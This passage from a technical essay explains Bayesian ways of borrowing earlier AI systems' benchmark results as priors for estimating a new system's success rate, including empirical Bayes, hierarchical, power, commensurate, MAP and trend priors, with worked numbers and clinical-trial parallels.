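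Ignoring what similar cases have in common causes the opposite error. The Stan case study uses the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in 1970. Without pooling, it estimates that the best of them would get a hit 40% of the time, a rate nobody had kept up for a whole season in about 30 years.

### Empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes estimates the parameters of the prior from the old results and then uses that prior as if the estimates were exact. It starts by separating real differences between systems from sampling noise:

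$$\text{observed variance}=\text{between-system variance}+\text{sampling noise}$$

The sampling variance of a rate $r$ measured on 50 tasks is about $r(1-r)/50$, which averages 0.0046 over the six systems. Subtracting this average from the total variance of 0.0176 leaves a between-system variance of 0.0130, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

The next step is to find the Beta distribution with this variance and the right mean. A Beta distribution with mean $m$ and prior weight $k$ has variance $m(1-m)/(k+1)$. Setting this equal to the between-system variance $v$ and solving for $k$ gives

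$$k=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1=\frac{0.42\times0.58}{0.0130}-1\approx17.7.$$

The two parameters are $km$ and $k(1-m)$, so the prior is about Beta(7.5, 10.3). Under this prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is between 0.21 and 0.65, and about a 6% probability that it exceeds 0.60. After the new runs, the posterior is Beta(21.5, 16.3), which has a mean of 0.57 and gives about a 35% probability that the rate exceeds 0.60.

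Under this prior, 300 old attempts carry as much weight as about 18 new ones. Testing the old systems on more tasks would not necessarily raise that weight. If the six observed rates were exact, all of the variance between them would be real, and the weight would fall to about 13 new attempts.

The same prior improves the estimates for the old systems. System 6 solved 60% of its tasks, but its estimate falls to (7.5 + 30) / (17.8 + 50), or 55%. System 1's estimate rises from 24% to 29%. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes sense because the highest and lowest observed scores are probably partly due to luck.

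Evaluators can also apply the formula in layers. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026), a paper on online advertising, estimates a separate prior weight for each layer of its data and uses each layer's estimate as the prior mean for the next layer down. For AI systems, the layers might be developer, model family and individual system.

Some evaluators estimate only the prior mean and choose the weight themselves. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took prior means from more than 17 million public responses, giving each benchmark equal influence, and set the weight at 2. In the example, this would give a posterior mean of 0.67. The low weight suited their goal of predicting results on new benchmarks of unknown difficulty. Their prior means predicted no better on average than a prior mean of 0.5. The six systems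 in the example attempted the same tasks as the new system, so their results should be more informative.

Empirical Bayes treats the estimated variance as known, even though an estimate from six systems is very imprecise. If the rates are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval for the observed variance runs from 0.007 to 0.106. Subtracting the sampling noise and applying the formula again gives a prior weight from about 1 to about 106. The new system's posterior mean could then be from 0.46 to 0.68, which is nearly the full range between complete pooling and a flat prior.

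### The full hierarchical model

A hierarchical model gives the common mean and the between-system variance their own prior distributions, so uncertainty about them carries through to the final answer. The model usually uses log-odds, $\eta=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, instead of the success rate $\theta$. Log-odds can take any value, so a normal distribution can describe them without predicting rates below 0% or above 100%. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 60% has log-odds of 0.41.

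Let $y_j$ be the number of tasks that system $j$ solved. The model is

$$y_j\sim\text{Binomial}(50,\theta_j),\qquad \log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=\eta_j,\qquad \eta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2)$$

$$\mu\sim\text{Normal}(0,1),\qquad \tau\sim\text{HalfNormal}(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the log-odds across systems and $\tau$ is their standard deviation. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, and the evaluator chooses its scale $s$ to reflect how large a spread seems plausible beforehand. When $\tau$ is zero, the model reduces to complete pooling.

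The prior for the new system is the predictive distribution for a system not yet seen. If $\mu$ and $\tau$ were known, exchangeability would mean that the new system's log-odds came from Normal($\mu$, $\tau^2$), and the old results would add nothing. Since they are unknown, the evaluator averages that normal distribution over every pair of values, weighted by how probable the old results make them:

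$$p(\eta_{\text{new}}\mid y)=\int\!\!\int \text{Normal}(\eta_{\text{new}}\mid\mu,\tau^2)\;p(\mu,\tau\mid y)\;d\mu\,d\tau$$

In practice, software draws thousands of pairs from the posterior for $\mu$ and $\tau$, draws one value of $\eta_{\text{new}}$ for each pair, and converts the results back to success rates. The variance of the predictive distribution is

$$\text{Var}(\eta_{\text{new}}\mid y)=\text{E}[\tau^2\mid y]+\text{Var}(\mu\mid y).$$

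The first term reflects differences between systems, and the second reflects uncertainty about their average. With $s=0.5$, the predictive distribution in the example puts 95% of its probability between about 0.18 and 0.70. This distribution is wider than the empirical Bayes prior, and it raises the prior probability of a rate above 60% from about 6% to about 9%.

### The prior on the between-system variance

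For the six systems, the best-fitting value of $\tau$ is about 0.5, but 0.2 and 1.0 each fit about a quarter as well. With the average at 42%, a $\tau$ of 0.2 puts 95% of systems between 33% and 52%, whereas a $\tau$ of 1.0 puts them between 9% and 84%. Six systems are too few to reliably distinguish these two values, because each system is only one draw from the population, however many tasks it attempts.

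The choice of $s$ therefore has a large effect on the answer. Fitting the model with three values of $s$ and then including the 14 successes in 20 runs gives approximately these results:

| Scale $s$ of the prior on $\tau$ | Posterior mean for the new system | Probability that its rate exceeds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 52% |

At 0.1, the prior implies that systems are nearly identical, and six results are too few to outweigh the prior. The other two values give similar probabilities of exceeding the threshold, one above 50% and one below.

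In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) explains why no prior for the between-group variance is neutral. The data can never rule out a variance of zero, so a prior that puts unlimited weight near zero will overwhelm them. The inverse-gamma prior, then common in statistical software, comes close to doing this when its parameters are very small. In data from eight experiments on coaching for a school test, inverse-gamma priors that were meant to be uninformative strongly constrained the estimated spread between schools. Even a small change in their parameters can affect the estimate.

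A uniform prior on the standard deviation avoids this problem but tends to overestimate the spread, which results in too little pooling. It also requires at least three groups, and Gelman worries about its long upper tail when there are only four or five. For small numbers of groups, he recommends the half-t family, which gives more weight to small values but still allows large ones. Polson and Scott argue for the half-Cauchy, a member of that family, as the default in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012). A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1.

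Evaluators still need to check these recommendations against what they know about AI systems. For example, if an evaluator would not be surprised to see one system solve 10% of the tasks and another solve 80%, a scale of 0.1 in log-odds is too small. Data on how much systems differed on similar benchmarks would be a better guide than a default from another field.

### HiBayES

HiBayES, which UK AISI introduced in 2025, is the main framework that applies such models to AI evaluations. It is a Python package that reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. Evaluators can nest questions within benchmarks, benchmarks within domains and domains within systems, and the model shares information between levels.

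In its first example, UK AISI's HiBayES paper analyses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimates success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. An average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The paper's overall estimate is instead midway between the two domain estimates, with an interval wide enough to include both. This reflects better than the average does how little can be inferred about a third domain from only two.

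The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on one coding and one reading benchmark, and ordinary significance tests had found the same two differences. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, partial pooling barely changed the estimates. UK AISI expects the method to be most useful for evaluations with fewer than 20 results.

That is closer to the third example, which covers four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, with ten attempts per task. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, but o1's only on easy and medium tasks. On most tasks, an AI model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. A statistical model that let success rates vary from task to task fitted the data better than one that didn't.

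Some of the priors in these examples would be risky for an evaluator with few systems. In the second example, UK AISI gives the standard deviation between models a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. This does little harm there because the benchmark estimates are based on so many questions. But an evaluator who used the same scale with six old systems and 20 new runs would almost rule out a rate above 60%, as the table above shows.

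None of the three examples uses results from earlier systems to build a prior for a new one. UK AISI defends informative priors based on past experience, including experience with models from the same developer, and proposes as an extension that posteriors be stored as priors for future evaluations. *HiBayES* provides the equations an evaluator would need, but no evidence on how well such priors predict new systems' results.

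### Abilities and difficulties

So far each system has had one success rate for the whole suite. Where the records include the result of every task, the evaluator can estimate the difficulty of the tasks too. The item response models introduced earlier do this. In the simplest version, known as the Rasch model, all tasks are equally sharp, and the probability $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ solves task $i$ satisfies

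$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\eta_j-b_i,\qquad \eta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2),\qquad b_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_b^2).$$

A system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when the system's ability $\eta_j$ equals the task's difficulty $b_i$. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the model fixes the average difficulty at zero.

The prior for the new system's ability is the same predictive distribution as before, but the task records add information about how difficult the tasks are. Suppose the six old systems solved 42% of all 50 tasks but 55% of the 20 that the new system attempted. Those 20 tasks are easier than average by about 0.52 on the log-odds scale. The new system's 70% success rate on them has log-odds of 0.85. Subtracting 0.52 leaves 0.33, which corresponds to a success rate of about 58% on the full suite. This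 correction is rough because it treats the 20 tasks as equally difficult, but it still moves the observed rate from above the threshold to below it.

Six systems give only six results per task, so the model also has to pool the difficulties across tasks. If all six solved a task, the best-fitting difficulty based on those results alone would be minus infinity. The normal distribution for $b_i$ keeps the estimate finite, at a value that depends on how much the other tasks vary in difficulty.

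UK AISI's GAIA model has this structure, with one term for the system and another for the task, plus terms for difficulty level and reasoning effort. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also suggests a hierarchy over models and questions. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues fit a prior to success rates across coding tasks to predict how often at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed. For one group of tasks, they found it helpful to include a separate probability that the success rate is exactly zero. The normal distributions in the Rasch model would represent such tasks as very hard, but not impossible.

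The Rasch model also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system. If the new system is unusually good at debugging and unusually bad at web search, a single ability can't describe it, and an evaluator who uses its results on one kind of task to predict its results on the other will be wrong. Models with several abilities per system, like the one Wu and colleagues use, relax this assumption, but fitting them requires results from more old systems.

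### Priors from a table of scores

Another approach skips abilities and difficulties and works directly from a table with one row per task and one column per earlier system. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a framework from Google DeepMind, calculate a prior mean for each task and a covariance for each pair of tasks. If $y_{ij}$ is system $j$'s score on task $i$, and there are $N$ systems, these are

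$$m_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}y_{ij},\qquad C_{ik}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(y_{ij}-m_i)(y_{kj}-m_k).$$

The mean is the average score of the earlier systems on the task. The covariance is positive when systems that did well on one task tended to do well on the other. Treating the new system's scores as normal, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a score $y_k$ on task $k$ changes the prediction for task $i$ to

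$$m_i+\frac{C_{ik}}{C_{kk}+\sigma^2}\,(y_k-m_k).$$

Suppose systems 4, 5 and 6 solved task A, and systems 3, 4, 5 and 6 solved task B. The prior means are 0.50 and 0.67, the variance for A is 0.30, and the covariance is 0.20. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.10 and the new system fails task A, its predicted score on task B falls by 0.5 × 0.50, from 0.67 to 0.42. If it solves task A, the prediction rises to 0.92. The evaluator can therefore update the forecast for task B after a single run of task A, without running task B.

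With only six old systems, however, these covariances are unreliable. A 50-task suite has 1,225 pairs of tasks, and some unrelated tasks will look closely linked by chance. Huang and colleagues illustrate the correlations with the scores of five models. If exactly two of five models solve each of two unrelated tasks, there is a one-in-ten chance that the same two solve both, making the tasks look perfectly correlated. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes far more earlier models than new observations, and their error bound becomes informative only when the number of models grows faster than the number of questions. Developers can meet this condition, as Huang and colleagues point out, by using the many intermediate versions a training project produces, but outside evaluators usually can't meet it.

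Tasks that no earlier system solved are a bigger problem for assessing dangerous capabilities, because such an assessment needs to detect when a system can do something new. For these tasks, the prior mean, variance and covariances are all zero. Taken literally, the formula predicts failure on them regardless of the new system's results on other tasks, and it would treat even an observed success as noise.

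Cordero Encinar and colleagues avoid this by choosing a form for the covariance instead of calculating it from the old scores. For pass-or-fail results, their prior covariance between two groups of tasks is

$$\alpha e^{-\beta d},$$

where $d$ is the share of earlier systems that got different results on the two groups. The method learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the new system's scores as they arrive. Every group has a prior variance of $\alpha$, including the tasks that all the old systems failed, so a success on one of them raises the forecast for the others. Six systems allow at most 64 different patterns of passes and failures, so many tasks in a large benchmark will share a group. The method assumes more noise in the individual scores of a large group, because a new system may well do better on some of its tasks than on others.

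This method also treats passes and failures as normally distributed, so its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tried models that keep predictions between 0 and 1 but found them slower and less accurate.

The choice of earlier models matters as much for these priors as for a Beta prior. Huang and colleagues group models by their patterns of scores on other benchmarks and build the prior only from models in the new model's group. If the group contains fewer than three models, the method gives no estimate. Cordero Encinar and colleagues suggest weighting earlier models by their similarity to the new one when information about the models is available.

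A table of past scores can't directly give a prior for tasks that no earlier system attempted. For these, Huang and colleagues use a language model to represent the text of each task as a list of numbers, then learn from old results how similarity in text relates to similarity in scores. The forecast for a new task then depends on whether tasks with similar text are also similar in difficulty.

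## Deciding how much weight the past results carry

The priors fitted so far carry as much weight as anywhere from 2 to 302 runs. Combined with the same 14 successes in 20 runs, they give posterior means from 0.68 down to 0.44, on either side of the 60% threshold. The evaluator has to choose a weight in that range, a problem medical statisticians have worked on since the 1970s.

### Borrowing from old control groups

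A clinical trial usually compares patients who receive a new treatment with a control group who receive the standard one. If earlier trials used the same standard treatment, their control patients can supplement the new control group, so the trial needs fewer new patients. Statisticians call this borrowing. According to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, Pocock asked in an early paper which historical data are relevant and how many additional patients they provide. The second question is about how much weight to give the past results.

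Pocock also proposed criteria for judging whether old controls are comparable, and *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) develops these into a list of questions to ask before using the controls. Two Alzheimer's trials described in *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* come close to the ideal. They had the same design, control treatment and inclusion criteria, their patients were similar at the start, and the same research group ran them one after the other.

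In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) counted 218 methods for using data from one patient population to draw conclusions about another. Of these, 184 were Bayesian, and they concluded that no method is best in every setting.

The formulas work equally well for AI systems, but the same assumptions apply. A standard treatment stays roughly the same from one trial to the next, whereas the scores in the example rise with every release. The four basic methods below don't account for this trend, so they all start from a prior mean that is probably too low.

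### The power prior

The power prior raises the likelihood of the old results to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{old results})\propto L(\theta\mid\text{old results})^{a_0}\,p_0(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood and $p_0$ is the prior the evaluator would use without any old results, usually a flat one. Setting $a_0$ to 0 discards the old results, and setting it to 1 pools them completely with the new ones. For values in between, each old attempt counts as a fraction $a_0$ of a new attempt, so $n_0$ old attempts have an effective sample size of $a_0n_0$.

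With a power of 0.1, the 126 successes and 174 failures count as 12.6 and 17.4. Adding them to Beta(1, 1) gives Beta(13.6, 18.4). After the new runs, the posterior is Beta(27.6, 24.4), with a mean of 0.53. Other powers give very different answers:

| Power | Prior weight, including 2 from the flat prior | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.68 | 80% |
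| 0.05 | 17 | 0.58 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 152 | 0.45 | Below 0.1% |
| 1 | 302 | 0.44 | Below 0.1% |

*hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for these priors, recommends trying several powers to see how much the posterior changes. Here the posterior changes a lot as the power goes from 0 to 0.1, and the formula doesn't show which value in that range to use. The hierarchical fit can help, since it gave a prior weight of about 18, which corresponds to a power of roughly 0.05.

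A fixed power fails when the old records are large. If each of the six systems had attempted 5,000 tasks instead of 50, a power of 0.1 would give the old results the weight of 3,000 new runs, and the 20 actual runs would hardly matter even if they clearly contradicted the prior. It is safer to choose the weight first and calculate the power from it. *Unit Information Prior for Adaptive Information Borrowing from Multiple Historical Datasets* (Jin and Yin, 2021) proposes a prior that controls the borrowed weight directly. When the old records are much larger than the new one, it suggests capping that weight at the number of new observations. With the original 50 tasks per system, the cap would be 20 runs, or a power of 0.067.

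Evaluators can also give each old record its own power, for instance to count system 6 more heavily than system 1, but they then have to justify six numbers instead of one.

### The commensurate prior

The commensurate prior treats the old and new rates as different but related. It centres the new system's log-odds on the old value:

$$\eta_{\text{new}}\sim\text{Normal}\left(\eta_{\text{old}},\,\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

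The precision $\lambda$, the inverse of the variance, measures how closely the evaluator expects the new system to agree with the old ones. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to complete pooling, and a $\lambda$ near zero gives the old results almost no influence.

Evaluators often give the precision $\lambda$ a prior of its own. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a "spike" near 200 for close agreement and a "slab" below about 3 for weak agreement. Suppose the six old systems count as one data set with a rate of 42%. If $\lambda$ is 200, the prior typically lets the new system's rate differ from 42% by only about two percentage points, and the posterior mean is 44%. If $\lambda$ is 1, the posterior mean is about 65%. The result therefore depends mostly on how the evaluator divides the prior probability between spike and slab.

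The precision is also hard to interpret because the same number means different things on different scales. Experts may be able to say whether a ten-point difference in success rates would surprise them but have no view on whether $\lambda$ should be 2 or 20.

Only evaluators with several old systems face another problem. Jin and Yin point out that the commensurate prior was built for a single old data set. The extension that Chen and colleagues use assumes that all the old data sets share the same underlying effects. In the example, this would mean that all six systems have the same success rate, which is inconsistent with the systems' results.

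### The meta-analytic-predictive prior

The meta-analytic-predictive prior, or MAP prior, is the medical name for the hierarchical model's predictive distribution for a new system. Let $x_j$ be the observed log-odds of old system $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ its sampling variance. If the between-system variance $\tau^2$ is known and the common mean has a flat prior, the MAP prior is

$$\eta_{\text{new}}\sim\text{Normal}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_jx_j}{\sum_j w_j},\;\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}+\tau^2\right),\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2+\tau^2}.$$

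The quantity to tune is $\tau$. The variance of the prior can't fall below $\tau^2$, however many tasks the old systems attempt, so a large record of past results can't overwhelm the new runs, whereas it can with a fixed power.

The difference is easy to see with a single old record, for which the three methods are equivalent if their tuning quantities are fixed. Wang and colleagues give the conversion, which is exact for normal data:

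$$a_0=\frac{1}{1+2\tau^2/\sigma^2},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{2\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the only old record is for system 6, which solved 30 of 50 tasks, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The sampling variance of its log-odds is about 1/12, so $a_0$ is 1/7 and the 50 attempts count as about 7. If it had solved 3,000 of 5,000 tasks, $a_0$ would fall to 1/601 and the 5,000 attempts would count as about 8. With a fixed power of 1/7, they would count as about 714.

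The MAP prior fails when the new system isn't exchangeable with the old ones, or when $\tau$ is wrong. Six systems are too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely, as the hierarchical fit showed. Jin and Yin also object that a single $\tau$ can't reflect that some old systems resemble the new one more than others do.

### Adding a vague component

The robust version of the MAP prior allows for the possibility that the old systems are a bad guide. It mixes the informative prior with a vague one:

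$$p(\theta)=w\,p_{\text{old}}(\theta)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

The weight $w$ is roughly the probability, judged before the new runs, that the new system belongs with the old ones. The new runs then update it:

$$w'=\frac{w\,Z_{\text{old}}}{w\,Z_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,Z_{\text{vague}}}$$

Each $Z$ is the probability that the component gave to the observed results in advance.

Take Beta(7.5, 10.3), the empirical Bayes approximation to the MAP prior, with a weight of 0.80, and Beta(1, 1) with a weight of 0.20. The informative component gave exactly 14 successes a probability of 0.029. The flat one gave every count from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1/21 or 0.048. The informative share therefore falls to

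$$\frac{0.80\times0.029}{0.80\times0.029+0.20\times0.048}\approx0.71.$$

The posterior is 71% Beta(21.5, 16.3) and 29% Beta(15, 7). Its mean is 0.60, and the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold is about 48%, compared with 35% under the informative prior alone.

This protection can have very little downside. *Comparing Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing and Synthetic Control Methods* (2026) found that, in a trial with 30 patients per arm, adding a vague component cut the effective sample size of a MAP prior from 8.9 patients to 3.3. The posterior mean stayed at 0.22, and neither the chance of detecting a real effect nor the false-positive rate changed.

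However, the vague component must not be too vague. A very wide distribution spreads its probability over so many values that it gives almost none to the results that occur. The informative component then gains weight even when it predicted those results badly. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) identifies this as a form of Lindley's paradox.

Suppose the evaluator replaces Beta(1, 1) with a normal distribution on the log-odds, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Most of its probability lies on success rates below 1% or above 99%, so it gives 14 successes a probability of about 0.009, and the informative share rises from 0.80 to 0.92. With a standard deviation of 100, the share rises to 0.99. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that choosing the mixture weight together with the width of the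 vague component prevents this. For success rates, Beta(1, 1) is sensible because it can't spread beyond 0 and 1.

### Checking for prior-data conflict

Before trusting any of these posteriors, the evaluator should check whether the new results would have been surprising under the prior. This is a calculation with the prior alone. For a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, the probability of exactly $x$ successes in $n$ runs is

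$$\binom{n}{x}\frac{B(a+x,\;b+n-x)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, available in any statistics package. Summing this from 14 to 20 under Beta(7.5, 10.3) gives about 0.06. A two-sided version, known as Box's p-value, adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that were no more likely than the observed one. Here it also includes 0, 1 and 2 successes, and comes to 0.08.

The same 14 successes conflict more with priors that give the past results more weight. The probability of 14 or more successes is 0.04 under the power prior with $a_0=0.1$, which is Beta(13.6, 18.4), and 0.01 under complete pooling. A low probability can therefore indicate that the prior has the wrong mean, or that it has a reasonable mean but too much weight.

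A p-value of 0.06 is mildly worrying, but it doesn't prove that the old and new data conflict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PPD-CPP*, warn against turning such a p-value directly into a discount on the old data, because p-values of this kind are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when both sets of data come from the same process. About 6% of systems with no conflict would therefore look at least this surprising in the same direction.

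The check can also miss a real conflict. With 20 runs, the one-sided probability falls below 0.05 only if there are at least 15 successes. A system with a true success rate of 70%, which is very unlikely under this prior, would reach 15 only 42% of the time.

When the prior and the new results conflict, the evaluator should look for the cause in the records. The most likely cause here is that scores have risen with every release. Lowering the weight on past results until the conflict disappears uses the new data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. An evaluator who wants protection against conflict should choose the prior's vague component and its weight before the runs.

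### Learning the discount from few runs

Several methods estimate the discount from the data to avoid this judgement. The normalised power prior gives $a_0$ a prior distribution, often uniform between 0 and 1, and updates it together with the success rate. It divides the discounted likelihood by a normalising constant that depends on $a_0$. An earlier version left this constant out, and *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains why that was a mistake. Without the constant, the answer can change because of factors in the likelihood that don't depend on the success rate, such as the number of orders in which 126 of 300 attempts could succeed, which has more than 80 digits.

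In the example, a uniform prior puts the average power at 0.5. After the new system succeeds in 14 of 20 runs, the average falls to about 0.38. If it had succeeded in 8 runs, almost exactly matching the old systems' combined rate, the average would have risen to about 0.52. The discount therefore barely differs between two results 30 percentage points apart. With an average power of 0.38, the old attempts still count as about 115 new ones, and the posterior mean for the success rate is about 0.50.

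An empirical Bayes version uses the single power that makes the new results most probable. That power is below 0.01, so the 300 old attempts count as about two, and the posterior mean is 0.66. The two methods use the same data, but their estimates differ by 16 points, so an evaluator who hoped to avoid choosing a weight in effect chooses one by choosing a method.

More runs would only partly solve this. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show that if the power has a Beta($p$, $q$) prior, its posterior gets no further than about Beta($p+\tfrac12$, $q$), even when the old and new data agree perfectly and both samples grow without limit. For a uniform prior, this raises the average power from 0.5 to 0.6. In their example, two trials of a drug for infectious diarrhoea had event rates of 71.5% among 270 patients and 70.9% among 302,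 yet the posterior for the power hardly differed from its prior.

They explain that one old and one new data set provide only two observations of how much data sets differ, no matter how many patients each contains. An evaluator can learn more about the right discount from the differences among the six old systems than from comparing the old systems with the new one.

*ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that, if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data, the learned power goes to zero as the data grow. Because the true rates of AI systems are never exactly equal, a large enough evaluation would eventually discard the old results. This does little harm, since by then the new runs are enough on their own. With samples of intermediate size, a learned discount can waste useful evidence, and *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) mentions simulations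 in which the method discounted large data sets more than the analysts wanted.

Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing the power (the weight given to past results), giving it an informative prior, or estimating it with empirical Bayes. With 20 runs, I would fix the weight in advance and add a vague component to the prior, because that at least makes the assumptions visible.

### What simulation comparisons found

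A simulation can show how often each method leads to the wrong decision, but an exact calculation is enough for this example. Suppose the evaluator requires stricter safeguards whenever the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 60% is more than one half.

| Prior | Successes needed, of 20 | Chance of acting if the true rate is 50% | Chance of acting if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
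| Beta(1, 1) | 13 | 13% | 90% |
| 80/20 mixture | 15 | 2% | 62% |
| Beta(7.5, 10.3) | 16 | 0.6% | 41% |

The informative prior almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses more than half of the systems whose true rate is 75%. An evaluator with a flat prior would get the same error rates by requiring 16 successes. When the data are a single count, changing the prior only changes the pass mark, so using past results can't reduce both kinds of error for every possible true rate. It improves decisions on average only if new systems' true rates tend to fall where the prior assigns high probability.

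This probably explains much of what Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, a much larger simulation. It was based on six medical case studies, mostly of adult results used to support trials in children. The new trial ranged from a sixth of the old trial's size to the same size, and the true effect was the same as in the old trial, half as large, or absent. Borrowing generally raised both the chance of detecting a real effect and the false-positive rate. At equal false-positive rates, the methods usually differed little in their chance of detecting a real effect.

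Borrowing improved the estimates when the old and new effects agreed. As the effects differed more, the benefit shrank, and the 95% intervals could contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. Commensurate priors with well-chosen settings gave the best balance overall. The fixed power prior estimated about as well when false-positive rates were similar, even though it can't adapt when old and new results conflict. However, Fauvel and colleagues excluded methods that model variation among several old studies. Modeling that variation is the main reason to use a MAP prior, and an evaluator with six old systems is in the situation those methods are designed for.

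Test-then-pool procedures often did badly. These test whether the old and new results differ significantly, then discard the old results if they do and pool everything if they don't. In the example, 13 successes in 20 differ significantly from the old rate at the usual 5% level, so the evaluator would discard the old results and estimate 0.64. With 12 successes, the difference isn't significant, so the evaluator would pool all 300 old attempts with the new ones and estimate 0.43, a drop of 21 percentage points because of one run.

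Adjusting the weight of past results when they conflict with new data reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024), the false-positive rate was about 10% for every method when 30% of the current control patients responded to treatment. When 35% responded, full borrowing raised the false-positive rate to between 17% and 24%, depending on the number of old patients. Power priors that adapt to the data kept it between 13% and 18%, but were somewhat less likely to detect a real effect. The five-point shift in the control response rate is small compared with the differences between successive systems in the example.

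A method's name is not a reliable guide to how much it borrows from past results. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* compared adaptive methods on the Alzheimer's data and found that a version of the power prior borrowed the most and the commensurate prior the least. Chen and colleagues reanalysed a melanoma trial of 426 patients using data from an older trial of 262. The estimated probability that the treatment worked ranged from 0.868 with a vague prior to 0.989 with a power prior that accounted for patients' characteristics. Their hierarchical and commensurate priors borrowed almost nothing, partly because they shared only the effects of patient characteristics between the trials, not the baseline risk. An evaluator could make the same mistake by sharing task difficulties between old and new systems but giving the new system's ability a vague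 prior.

The closest test outside medicine comes from education. In *Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing of Historical Information*, Kaplan, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran simulations and analysed the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using data from earlier rounds going back to 2003. Hierarchical borrowing did about as well as complete pooling and power priors when the old data resembled the new, and at least as well as the alternatives, often better, when the old data varied and differed from the new. Like an AI benchmark, PISA changes its design between rounds and tests a population that may itself have changed. But each round tests thousands of students, so Kaplan and colleagues could measure the difference between old and new results much more precisely than an evaluator can with 20 runs.

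## Allowing for change from one system to the next

Every fit so far has treated the six earlier systems as exchangeable, although each solved more tasks than the one before it. If release order carried no information, all 720 orders of their counts would be equally likely, and only one of them rises at every step. The evaluator should therefore estimate the trend across systems, because the average describes systems that have since been surpassed.

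### A trend prior for the example

In log-odds, the six observed rates are −1.15, −0.75, −0.49, −0.16, 0.08 and 0.41. A least-squares line through them rises by 0.30 per release and reaches 0.72 at the seventh, which converts to a success rate of 67%. A line fitted to the percentages gives the same forecast for the seventh system, but it passes 100% by the twelfth.

A Beta prior with a mean of two-thirds and the same weight as the empirical Bayes prior (about 18 runs) is Beta(12, 6). 95% of its probability lies between 0.44 and 0.86, and 74% lies above the 60% threshold, compared with about 6% for the prior that ignored order. After 14 successes in 20 runs, the posterior is Beta(26, 12).

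| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 80% |
| Order ignored, Beta(7.5, 10.3) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 35% |
| Trend, Beta(12, 6) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 87% |

The flat prior and the trend prior give the same posterior mean, but the trend prior gives a narrower interval (0.53 to 0.82, versus 0.48 to 0.85). The prior-data conflict from the previous section also disappears. The probability of 14 or more successes is 0.50 under the trend prior, Beta(12, 6), compared with 0.06 under the prior that ignored order.

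An evaluator who adds a trend only after noticing the conflict uses the new runs twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. The rise is obvious from the old results alone, so the evaluator can include the trend before looking at the new runs. The evaluator can also allow for the trend being wrong by giving the trend prior 80% of the weight and the flat prior 20%. The new runs raise the trend prior's weight to 92%, and the probability of exceeding the threshold is then 86%.

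So far, the only reason for using a weight of 18 is to make the two informative priors comparable. The weight of a trend prior needs its own justification, which depends on how the evaluator thinks the population of systems changes.

### Models for a moving population

The simplest model is a regression. Each system's log-odds follow a line, with some scatter around it:

$$\eta_j=\alpha+\beta x_j+\varepsilon_j,\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2)$$

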